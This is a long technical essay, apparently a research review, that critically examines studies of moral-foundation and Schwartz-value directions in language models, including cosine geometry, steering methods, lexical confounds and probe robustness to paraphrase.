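If the theory's two categories shaped the model's geometry, care, fairness and liberty would be closer to each other than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.265 for pairs within a category and 0.260 for pairs across categories. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. The theory's division never ranked higher than fourth among these in OLMo-2 1B, which corresponds to p-values of 0.40 to 0.80.

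This test could not have supported the theory at the usual threshold of 0.05, because even ranking first among ten gives a p-value of 0.10. The size of the difference is more informative. It ranged from −0.014 to 0.007 across layers, so even if noise had halved it, the true difference would be negligible. Reblitz-Richardson also found no grouping in OLMo-2 7B or in OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks. All three models come from one laboratory and were trained on comparable text. The evidence for the two categories is weak in people too, so finding no grouping doesn't show that the model's arrangement differs from the human one.

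The closest foundations in the last layer were loyalty, authority and liberty, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.42. The theory puts liberty in a different category from the other two, but liberty and authority both concern who may tell whom what to do. Because the probes contrast moral sentences with neutral ones, their directions preserve this shared subject. A sentence about defying a tyrant could therefore be close to one about obeying an officer, although they support opposite attitudes to power.

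Reblitz-Richardson puts more emphasis on care and sanctity, which fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. The paper suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. Yet in all three layers with published cosines, care and sanctity were less similar than the average pair of foundations. A clustering procedure has to assign every item to a cluster, so these two may have been grouped because the other foundations were more similar to each other.

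### When two foundations conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also used 300 dilemmas written by a language model, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to spare a dying patient hours of pain, which sets care against authority. A probe for each pair gave a dilemma direction. Averaged over layers, 9.1 percent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 3.9 percent for planes of two other foundations. Dilemma directions therefore reflect the foundations involved, but only slightly.

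Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remaining 90 percent as a representation of the conflict itself. Noise and style are simpler explanations. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. If all the estimated directions were 45 degrees off, a dilemma direction that actually lay in the plane would appear to have only about a quarter of its squared length there. The dilemmas also differ in style from the foundation sentences, since they are small narratives rather than plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the separate clustering of the two sets of directions to this difference.

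The two foundations contributed about equally to the part in the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents both moral claims without resolving the conflict between them. But a text that mentions a suffering patient and a broken rule would produce equal contributions whether or not the model had resolved the conflict, and in this example the nurse has already made her choice.

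### Does the dataset matter more than the foundation?

The comparison with published vignettes raises a more serious doubt. Reblitz-Richardson computed the directions with the same estimator, but in OLMo-2 7B, the original and vignette directions for the same foundation had an average cosine of only 0.16. Directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 within the original dataset and 0.62 within the vignettes. The care direction from one dataset is therefore typically closer to that dataset's authority direction than to the other dataset's care direction.

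The method partly explains the contrast. Reblitz-Richardson used a shared set of neutral sentences here, which makes the directions within a dataset look more alike. Also, the 0.41 and 0.62 figures come from layer 8, while the 0.16 figure comes from layer 12. But the average for the vignettes was at least 0.42 at every layer, so the choice of layer probably can't explain the whole gap.

Having only five vignettes per foundation adds noise, but this can't explain the gap either, because noise would also lower the cosines among the vignette directions, and those were the highest of all. If two directions with independent errors have a cosine of 0.62, each must typically have a cosine of at least 0.79 (the square root of 0.62) with its error-free version. Correcting for errors of that size raises 0.16 to 0.21. Also correcting for errors in the original directions, based on their cosine of 0.41,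 raises the result to about 0.32, which is still below the uncorrected 0.41. However, this calculation treats the two layers as equivalent.

The dataset thus seems to affect these directions more than the foundation does. The cosine between the care direction from one dataset and the authority direction from the other would show whether the foundation matters at all. If it were also about 0.16, the agreement between datasets would come entirely from what all moral sentences share. Reblitz-Richardson reports cosines only for matching foundations.

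### Twenty values on a circle

Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, allows a more detailed test. The circle summarises questionnaires about which values people consider important. Two values are neighbours if people who prioritise one tend to prioritise the other. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the original ten values came from surveys of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and the refined 19 from surveys of 6,059 people in ten countries.

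Abootorabi and colleagues used 20 values, the refined 19 plus one for objectivity. Spacing them equally around a circle puts 18 degrees between neighbours, so two values k steps apart should have a cosine similarity of cos(18° × k). This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Equal spacing is an assumption that Yeste and Rosso (2026) also make in *Beyond Independent Labels*, though they call it one reasonable choice among several.

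For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues took 200 questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. About 97 percent of their collection came from arguments that people had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers for these. In a manual check, 89 of 100 generated answers were valid. They then computed a direction for each of the 20 values, subtracted the mean direction from each, and correlated the cosines between all 190 pairs of directions with the cosines expected from the circle.

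They did this for seven steering methods. Four derive a direction from where the two kinds of answer lie in the model's hidden states. The other three look for any direction that makes the model choose the value-aligned answer. The table shows the rank correlations with the circle, including those for hidden states without any contrast between answers.

| How the direction was obtained | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
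|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Path that follows a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Hidden states of value-aligned answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Optimised on preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Optimised on the probability of the answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
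| One-step approximation to training | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The circle appears in directions that summarise texts but is nearly absent from directions optimised for their effect on answers. Many directions can push a model towards the desired answer, and the optimisation does not favour those that resemble the model's own representation of the value. In Qwen3.5 9B, the optimised directions steered almost as well as the others, raising the share of value-aligned answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7. How well a direction steers is therefore poor evidence of how the model arranges values. The gap was larger in Llama, where the optimised directions raised the share by 6.0 to 7.5 points and three of the other four raised it by more than 17.

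The correlation increased with size within model families, for instance from 0.25 in the 0.8B version of Qwen3.5 to 0.46 in the 9B version. Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that newer families follow the circle more closely, but this is less certain. Their comparison of families gives a correlation of 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B using the difference in means, while their comparison of methods gives 0.50 for what appears to be the same measurement. If the higher figure is correct, Llama would follow the circle more closely than the newer Qwen3.5.

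Every method's correlation was lower in the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 than in the base model. The team suggests that instruction tuning erodes the arrangement of values a model learned from text. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models.

### 190 pairs from 20 values

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51, but they calculate it as if the 190 cosines were independent observations. The cosines all come from 20 directions, and each direction is used in 19 of them. An error in the direction for tradition, for example, would change all 19 of its cosines.

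Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 20 values formed four tight clusters, one for each quarter of the circle. There would still be 190 cosines, but four clusters can be ordered around a circle in only three ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. The correct order would therefore arise by chance one time in three.

A better test would shuffle the values around the circle many times and count how often a random order fits the cosines as well as Schwartz's does. Shuffling keeps the dependence between the pairs. A correlation of 0.51 would probably still be unusual, but much more likely than one in ten trillion.

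Yeste and Rosso used a random order of values as a control in a related task, predicting which values a sentence expresses. When they trained a classifier to avoid predicting values far from the right one on the circle, a random circle reduced such errors as much as Schwartz's did, so the benefit didn't depend on Schwartz's order. When they instead adjusted the predictions after training, only Schwartz's order made the predictions noticeably more consistent with the theory.

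The names of the values also make part of the test easy. Eleven of the 190 pairs consist of two subdivisions of the same value, such as "universalism: nature" and "universalism: tolerance", which are at most three steps apart on the circle. If these 11 pairs all had the same high cosine and the other 179 all had the same low cosine, the rank correlation with the circle would be about 0.35. The best results are higher, so they must reflect some further structure. But leaving out these pairs would show more clearly whether the model places benevolence opposite power or merely places two kinds of universalism close together.

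### Texts that express several values

The labels could also explain the circle. The arguments come from *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023), and many are labelled with more than one value. For instance, an argument that giving openly to the poor encourages others to do so is labelled as both benevolence and universalism. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that annotators for part of the dataset were told to select one to five values per argument. The 9,324 arguments became about 25,500 question-and-answer sets, or about 2.7 per argument.

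Suppose a model represents benevolence and universalism by two perpendicular unit vectors, b and u, and a quarter of the texts labelled with each value also express the other. The differences in means are then b + 0.25u and u + 0.25b. Their cosine is 0.5/1.0625 = 0.47, although b and u themselves have a cosine of 0. If people usually express neighbouring values together, this overlap in the labelled texts could produce a circular arrangement even if the model's own value vectors don't have one.

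Values in ordinary text seem to occur together roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. *Value Faces* (2026) had a language model rate how strongly the conversations in people's chat logs expressed each of ten Schwartz values. The ratings of neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26, and those of opposite values −0.17. The analysis used no hidden states. A language model trained on text about the theory might also rate conversations in line with it.

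Other combinations of labels should weaken the circle. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give two examples of arguments labelled with both "security: societal" and "universalism: concern", two values that are seven steps apart on the circle and should have a cosine of −0.59. They chose the examples to illustrate arguments about justice, so the examples may not be typical. Counting how often each pair of labels occurs together and correlating the counts with distance on the circle could settle the question, but Abootorabi and colleagues do not report this.

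They report three checks that repeated the analysis with different texts. With 200 new examples per value, the difference in means had a correlation of 0.44 in Qwen3.5 and 0.53 in Llama. With paraphrased questions and answers, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.49. These results make it unlikely that the circle depends on a particular sample or on exact wording. But the new examples have the same mixture of labels, and paraphrasing an argument about economic sanctions doesn't change its topic. About four fifths of the original arguments come from a collection covering only 71 controversial topics, so values could look similar because people invoke them in the same debates.

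For the third check, Abootorabi and colleagues chose arguments labeled with a single value where possible. Some values had too few of these, so only about half of the texts had one label. The correlation for the difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen3.5 and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama, and the correlation for sparse autoencoder features in Qwen3.5 fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for hidden states without a contrast fell too, and they attribute part of the decline to the changed sample. But the correlations would also fall if texts with several labels had been creating part of the circle. Since about half of the texts still had several labels, the remaining correlations are uncertain estimates of the correlations for single-value texts.

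### Steering one value and measuring another

If the directions reflect relations between values, steering a model towards one value should make it favour compatible values and reject opposed ones. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured how often the model chose answers aligned with each of the other 19. They removed the average effect of each steering direction and each tested value to isolate effects specific to each pair. Directions that followed the circle more closely produced steering effects closer to the expected pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across seven methods and two models.

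This result shows that the geometry affects the model's answers, but it doesn't rule out the explanation from labels, because the test answers come from the same collection. If many answers labelled as universalism also express benevolence, steering towards benevolence will favour them even if the model represents no connection between the two values. The team also argues that geometry predicts the pattern better than steering success does, but the correlations were 0.84 and 0.78, and with 14 observations that difference is too small to mean much.

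Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the comparison of methods with six moral foundations and 1,200 examples based on Reddit comments to see whether their conclusions depended on Schwartz's theory. With the difference in means, cosines were about 0.10 higher between foundations in the same category than between foundations in different categories. With the optimised directions, the gap was between −0.03 and 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson found no grouping, but used different categories. That study put care, fairness and liberty together, while Abootorabi and colleagues put care with equality and assigned proportionality to the binding foundations.

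They give no p-value for the grouping. A test like Reblitz-Richardson's would compare the 15 ways of choosing two foundations out of six, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/15, or about 0.067. Neither study could therefore have confirmed the two categories at the 0.05 level with such a test.

The Schwartz circle has more support. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also recovers it, using ten directions obtained in a different way. The safest conclusion is that texts about compatible values tend to have similar directions in several base models. It is still unclear how much of this similarity comes from the model's concepts and how much comes from texts that express both values or discuss the same topics.

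### Do separate directions support moral pluralism?

Moral Foundations Theory is pluralist because it holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns. A rival view is that people judge acts wrong because they perceive harm in them, so they judge betrayal and desecration wrong only as forms of harm. If a model trained on human writing has six separate moral directions, it may seem that human morality has at least six parts.

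The number of directions is poor evidence that values are arranged as a psychological theory predicts, because it depends on the researcher's list of labels. Six labels produce six probes and so six directions. A theory of morality as cooperation, which Reblitz-Richardson mentions as an alternative, has seven domains and would presumably produce seven directions. The groups that formed without labels barely matched the foundations.

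Partly similar foundation directions fit both pluralism and the view that all wrongs are harms. Burns and fractures are both injuries, but texts about them differ, and a model could easily have a direction for each. Similarly, betraying a friend and desecrating a grave could be harms to different kinds of victim. The part that the directions share would then represent harm, and the rest would represent who was harmed and how. A pluralist can just as easily attribute the shared part to emotional tone or to the general vocabulary of praise and blame.

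The published cosines are slight evidence against the harm view. If every foundation were a form of harm, one might expect the care direction, which represents concern about harm, to be most similar to the others. It was the least similar in all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson reports cosines. At layer 7, its average cosine with the other five was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for loyalty and authority. The care direction was about as stable as the loyalty and authority directions in that layer, so noise doesn't explain the difference. But the difference is only 0.06 in one small model, and a defender of the harm view could reply that the sentences written to illustrate care cover only the most obvious harms.

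A stronger test would use judgments of wrongness. Researchers could write about acts of disloyalty that people rate as harmless, such as a soldier secretly burning his own regiment's flag at home. They could then ablate a harm direction, computed from accidents and injuries with no wrongdoer, and check whether the model still classifies the acts as wrong. If it did, its judgments of loyalty would not depend on that representation of harm. If it stopped, the result would support the harm view, provided that ablating other directions of similar strength did not have the same effect.

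Even a clear result would describe only what one model has learned about how people write about morality. It would be indirect evidence of how people make moral judgments, since they may reach a judgment by imagining a victim and then explain it in terms of loyalty. It would not show whether there really are several basic values. A model trained on ancient medical texts would presumably have separate directions for blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile, but this would not be evidence that health depends on a balance of four humours.

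## How can word choice alone produce a value direction?

Texts about loyalty use different words from texts about authority, and both use different words from neutral texts. These differences are enough to give each value its own direction, even if the vectors don't encode how the words in a sentence fit together.

### From word counts to a direction

Suppose we represent each text by the average of the stored vectors of its words, which is what averaging over tokens gives before the first layer. Let e(w) be the stored vector of the word w, and let p_A(w) be the share of a text's words that are w, averaged over the texts in set A. The average vector of set A is then the sum of p_A(w)e(w) over the whole vocabulary, and the difference in means between sets A and B is

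μ_A − μ_B = Σ_w [p_A(w) − p_B(w)] e(w).

Words that are equally common in both sets cancel out. Each remaining word contributes its vector, weighted by how much more common it is in one set than in the other. Word order doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose a betrayal set contains four sentences ("He betrayed her", "She betrayed him", "He deceived her", "She deceived him") and a neutral set replaces "betrayed" with "greeted" and "deceived" with "phoned". Each verb makes up a sixth of the words in its set, and the pronouns cancel when the neutral set's average word vector is subtracted from the betrayal set's. The betrayal direction is therefore a weighted sum of four word vectors, [e(betrayed) + e(deceived) − e(greeted) − e(phoned)] / 6.

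Let these vectors be (6, 1), (6, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction is then (2, 0), so a text's projection is the average of its words' first coordinates. Suppose that "never" has a first coordinate of 1, perhaps because it often appears in complaints, and that every other word has a first coordinate of 0.

| Sentence | Sum of first coordinates | Number of words | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
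| He betrayed her | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| He never betrayed her | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| He betrayed her again yesterday | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| He greeted her | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| He sold her out | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The midpoint between the two sets is 1, so the direction classifies the denial as a betrayal. The denial also scores higher than a real betrayal that has two extra words. The word "often" would cause the same small drop from 2 to 1.75 if it had the same first coordinate as "never", so the drop does not reflect negation. "He sold her out" scores 0 although it means he betrayed her. "The spy betrayed the king" and "The king betrayed the spy" would get the same score.

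Such a direction can still work on words that were not in the original sentences. The stored vector for "cheated" is probably close to the one for "deceived", so "He cheated her" would also score high. Success on new vocabulary therefore does not show that a direction reflects more than word choice.

### What attention changes

Attention can give "betrayed" a different hidden state after "never" than after "he". The same algebra still isolates a lexical part. Let g(w) be the average hidden state of the word w at some layer, taken over a large body of ordinary text. Every hidden state is then g(w) plus a remainder that depends on the context, and

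μ_A − μ_B = Σ_w [p_A(w) − p_B(w)] g(w) + (r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the average remainders in the two sets. A correct response to "never" has to come from the remainders, because the first term depends only on which words occur and how often.

Two features of the architecture help preserve lexical content. In the residual stream, the stored vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Information also flows only from left to right, so the first three hidden states are identical in "He betrayed her" and "He betrayed her only in a dream", and averaging over tokens includes them in both cases.

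Using the last token avoids summing over words directly, but attention can copy the identity of earlier words to the last position. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied attention heads that copy exact tokens and others that copy word meanings. In Llama-2-7b, they tested whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" comes out closest to "Beijing". Accuracy on such analogies rose from 47 percent with raw hidden states to 80 percent when they transformed the states with the weights of the meaning-copying heads. The weights of the token-copying heads worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding". These results suggest that hidden states mix word form and meaning, but that the two can be partly separated.

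Many embedding models also have trouble with pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports this problem and attributes it to learning a word's meaning from the words around it. It found that further training on synthetic examples improved the results considerably. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to train on negated sentences, after which BERT and similar models still had difficulties.

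*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that match texts with images, adding "not" to a concept's name changed its vector by 31 percent of the vector's length. The direction of the change was fairly consistent across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. But to produce the right scores on a betrayal direction, the effect of a word like "never" has to depend on the verb. If "never" always added the same vector, it would lower the score of "He greeted her" by as much as the score of "He betrayed her", although only "He never betrayed her" denies a betrayal.

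### Lexical content in the later layers

Lexical content could still disappear as a text passes through the layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models. In one test, they compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words. For example, "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" should be closer to "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon" than to "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The first and third sentences contain the same words, so averaging the stored vectors would give the same result for both.

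All the models made errors of this kind at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but they often failed when it changed only an attribute or a relation. This matters for values because who did what to whom often determines whether an act was wrong.

Rizwan's team also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify a token from its hidden state. Probe accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. Results on the paraphrase test were also worst in roughly the same middle layers, so meaning was not clearest where word identity was faintest. Performance on standard tasks such as classification and retrieval also stagnated or fell there.

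Word identity can be hard to decode at a layer even if meaning does not dominate there. Rizwan and colleagues typically trained their probes on only about 150,000 tokens, so the middle layers may contain word identity in a form that takes more examples to learn. Many of the cosines between moral foundations came from layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, near the middle of its 16 layers, although Rizwan and colleagues did not test that model.

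The effect can be large. BERTScore grades summaries by comparing the hidden states of their tokens with those of a reference text. For 500 documents, researchers had a language model write texts that reused the document's words but were about something else. These texts scored at least as high on BERTScore as the genuine summary in 64 percent of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, failed in 20 percent of cases. Few real texts are this misleading, so these figures are closer to worst cases than to typical error rates.

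Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 English words with at least two distinct meanings, such as "bank", and paired sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both, or neither. For each pair, they computed the cosine between the activations inside the feed-forward steps at the target word. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

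They summarise this with a ratio R. Its numerator is the difference between those two cosines, and its denominator is the cosine when both word and meaning are shared minus the cosine when neither is. If word and meaning contribute W and M to the similarity and the contributions add up, then R = (W − M)/(W + M), and the word's share of the total is W/(W + M) = (1 + R)/2.

| Model | R, first layer | R, middle layer | R, last layer |
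|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

In GPT-2, the word's share falls from 87 percent in the first layer to 65 percent in the last. The decline is not steady in every model. In LLaMA-2 13B, R drops to 0.26 by layer 10 but returns to 0.48 by layer 20. Synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning, which would lead these measurements to understate the importance of meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa also measured single words rather than whole texts.

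Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36 percent of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its meanings, and quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2 barely changed this share. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such features encode the word form, but that doesn't always follow. Their main example responds similarly to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot" and "church", but it is active on nearly half of all inputs, so it can hardly be detecting any particular word.

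Removing 20 dimensions associated with word form reduced the gap between sharing a word and sharing a meaning by 37 to 51 percent, and removing 50 reversed it. The dimensions came from only 62 words, so the result may not hold for other words. Neither study examined values. They make it likely that a value direction from a later layer still contains lexical content, but they don't show how much.

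### How value data sets invite the problem

Moral vocabulary is the most obvious source of lexical bias, because people usually describe betrayal with words like "betrayed". *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures this bias with lexical baselines, the accuracy a classifier reaches from word counts alone. The standard moral pairs swap a single word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A second set keeps the act and changes the context that makes it right or wrong. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. The table compares both sets with pairs about sentiment and grammar, using early training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B.

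| Data set | Example of the contrast | Accuracy from word counts | Training step at which probes averaged 70% | Average probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral status from context | protect / humiliate | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | correct / wrong word order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

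The probes succeeded earlier on data sets that were easier for word counts. A list of words is therefore enough to reach all but ten points of the standard probe's 96 percent. Even those ten points could come from word choice, because word counts treat "betrayed" and "deceived" as unrelated, while their stored vectors are probably similar. An average of stored vectors would be a stricter baseline.

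The second set is a clear improvement, and probes trained on it transferred well to pairs that shared almost none of its contrasting words. But Reblitz-Richardson describes those words as individually mild, and "humiliate" and "guilty" are not neutral.

Prompt templates can distort results as much as loaded words can. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish moral from neutral prompts. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", as in "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, they found 91 features, whose average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Swapping the endings showed that the features had mostly been detecting the word "morally", as activation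 fell to 0.007 on the moral prompts and rose to 0.096 on the neutral ones.

The pattern held in all 14 autoencoders they examined, on new phrases that five annotators had checked. When the prompt ended with "morally", the features were 70 to 99 percent as active on descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, as on moral ones. Removing the word reduced their activity on moral phrases to between 1 and 33 percent of its previous level. Features chosen by comparing moral prompts with prompts about manners, prudence, taste or evidence in the same template distinguished moral from descriptive phrases better. In 11 of the 14 autoencoders, these features were only 9 to 40 percent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones.

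The models may still represent what the phrases are about. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, a classifier using the output of ten attention heads correctly identified which of the five standards a phrase involved 83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But words such as "stealing" or "hedges" could also reveal the standard, and ten randomly chosen heads did equally well.

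Seed words cause a similar problem, as the pleasant and unpleasant verbs behind the moral direction in BERT showed. Dictionaries can also mislead when researchers use them to check a result. Yu and colleagues tested whether their moral features lie close to the vectors of words from a moral dictionary, but a feature that responded only to dictionary words would easily pass. They also scored their texts with VADER, a tool that rates sentiment largely from a word list. Texts about loyalty averaged +0.21 and texts about authority −0.19, so cheerful and grim vocabulary could help separate the two foundations. The team's own point is still valid, because these scores make it unlikely that all the foundations share one negative tone.

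If one language model writes all the texts, its habits of wording become part of the data. It may use "stood by" in every second sentence about loyalty, and new sentences from the same model will repeat the phrase. The problem is worse when the two sets of texts being compared come from different sources, as in Abootorabi and colleagues' collection of existing arguments and generated neutral answers. Each of their 20 directions may include a difference in writing style, although subtracting the mean direction removes whatever all 20 share.

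The texts also differ in length and subject matter. A loaded word makes up a fifth of a five-word sentence but a twentieth of a twenty-word one, so short texts more strongly influence which words dominate the direction. Moral sentences are nearly always about people, while neutral ones may be about objects.

Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads most important for moral answers carried about a fifth more of the total effect for judgments of conduct than for descriptions of things, such as the weather or strawberries. They then tested descriptions of good and bad events in people's lives, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same for these descriptions as for judgments of conduct. Comparing judgments of conduct only with descriptions of things would have made a difference between people and things look like a response to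 norms.

### Are words and concepts really separate?

One objection is that lexical and conceptual content are not sharply distinct. Someone who has the concept of cruelty normally knows what "cruel" means, and if a speaker never called it cruel to torment an animal, we would doubt that they had the concept. People also learn such concepts largely by hearing others use the words. On this view, a direction built from "cruel", "vicious" and "merciless" captures part of the concept.

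The vectors for "betrayed" and "deceived" are similar because people use the words in similar ways, so even a plain average of stored word vectors carries some meaning. A story that contains "betrayed" usually describes a betrayal, so a direction based on word choice alone might be enough for a librarian looking for such stories.

But knowing what "cruel" means includes knowing what it contributes to a sentence. Someone who took "He was never cruel" as an accusation would not understand the word. A sum of word vectors cannot contain this knowledge, however good each vector is. The objection therefore gives a reason to demand more of a direction than sensitivity to the right words. Whether a direction meets this demand can be a matter of degree. We can compare how far a text's projection moves when the wording changes and the facts stay the same with how far it moves when the facts change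 and the wording hardly does.

Negation is the simplest case. "He never betrayed her" should score high on a direction meant to track the topic of betrayal, but not on one meant to track whether somebody committed a betrayal. Contrasting text about betrayal with neutral text tends to produce a direction for the topic, and researchers make a mistake only if they then treat it as tracking whether a betrayal happened.

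A sentence can quote a word like "betrayed" without describing a betrayal. "'Betrayed' has eight letters" is only about the word, and "Her brother called it a betrayal" reports an opinion that may be unfair. A direction for betrayal itself should not respond to the first sentence, and should respond to the second only as far as the rest of the story supports the brother.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the term "vocabulary trap" for a hypothetical case in which incidental wording changes a model's verdict, or its substantive reasons, although the morally relevant content is the same. Testing for this requires paraphrases that someone has independently judged to be equivalent. These are hard to write because moral words often convey facts. "He took the money" is not equivalent to "He stole the money", since only the second means that he had no right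 to it. A projection that changes between these two sentences may be correctly reflecting that difference.

The hardest requirement is to recognise wrongs described without moral words. "She told the soldiers which barn he was sleeping in" contains no word for betrayal. She betrayed him if he was hiding from the soldiers and had trusted her, but she helped him if he was injured and had sent her to fetch them. A direction for betrayal should separate these two stories even though both contain the same sentence.

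## What remains of the direction when the words change?

A direction that tracks betrayal should still separate the two stories about the barn when someone retells them in other words. Researchers have tested value directions by changing the labels, the phrasing, the construction, individual words and the language. Each change removes only some of the verbal cues a direction might depend on.

### Random labels

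Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe to predict these labels from hidden states. "Betrayed" and "phoned" might get the label 1, and "deceived" and "greeted" the label 0. The probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. If it learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence that the model encodes a concept.

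Comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels, with the texts and type of probe held fixed, detects memorisation of individual words but not reliance on lexical content in general. "Betrayed" and "deceived" probably have similar stored vectors, so a probe can learn a label they share more easily than a random split between them. It can therefore do much better on the real labels and still depend entirely on word choice.

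Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, cite control tasks as a reason not to trust accuracy alone, but set three other conditions instead. Probes for different ethical theories should transfer unevenly to one another's scenarios, disagreement between probes should predict inconsistent answers, and both patterns should recur across model families. Their results met all three conditions, but the probes' predictions changed when the team rephrased the scenarios.

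### Rephrasing scenarios about five ethical theories

The scenarios came from ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sections for deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice and commonsense morality. For each section, Xu and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's hidden state in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3 70B, probe accuracy ranged from 84 percent for utilitarianism to 95 percent for virtue.

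The researchers then tested each probe on the other sections, at a layer about 65 percent of the way through the model. The deontology probe was 67 percent accurate on virtue scenarios, while the commonsense probe was 51 percent accurate on justice scenarios, about the same as guessing. The probes' confidence stayed high even where they failed. The researchers took the uneven results as strong evidence that models do not reduce ethics to one dimension of good and bad.

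To study disagreement, they compared the probabilities p_d and p_u that the deontology and utilitarianism probes gave for the same scenario. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, and the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

Probe probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If either probe gives 0.5, the conflict is 0. The team generated ten answers per scenario for a set of high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios, and measured inconsistency by how evenly the answers split between the two options. Conflict correlated with inconsistency at 0.36 in Mistral 7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3 70B.

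These correlations come from scenarios in the top and bottom quarters of conflict scores, which makes them stronger than they would be in a random sample. Only 62 scenarios were usable in Mistral and Llama. Xu and colleagues also warn that difficult scenarios may cause both the probes' disagreement and the inconsistent answers.

The paraphrase check reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions had a low correlation. Xu and colleagues concluded that the probes rely partly on surface features of the benchmark, and that this qualifies all their claims about ethical frameworks. They don't give the correlation's value, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. If a probe is 95 percent accurate on both versions and both labels are equally common, its predictions for the two versions must agree at least 90 percent of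 the time, which gives a correlation of at least 0.8. A low correlation would mean that such a probe had become much less accurate. For a probe with 84 percent accuracy, the minimum is only 0.36, so a fairly low correlation could arise without any loss of accuracy.

A probe may fail on paraphrases because the rephrasing altered a morally relevant fact or because it broke the format that the probe was trained on. The failure of these particular probes also does not show that the models lack a representation of duty or justice, since a probe trained on more varied texts might find one.

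### Why uneven transfer did not rule out surface cues

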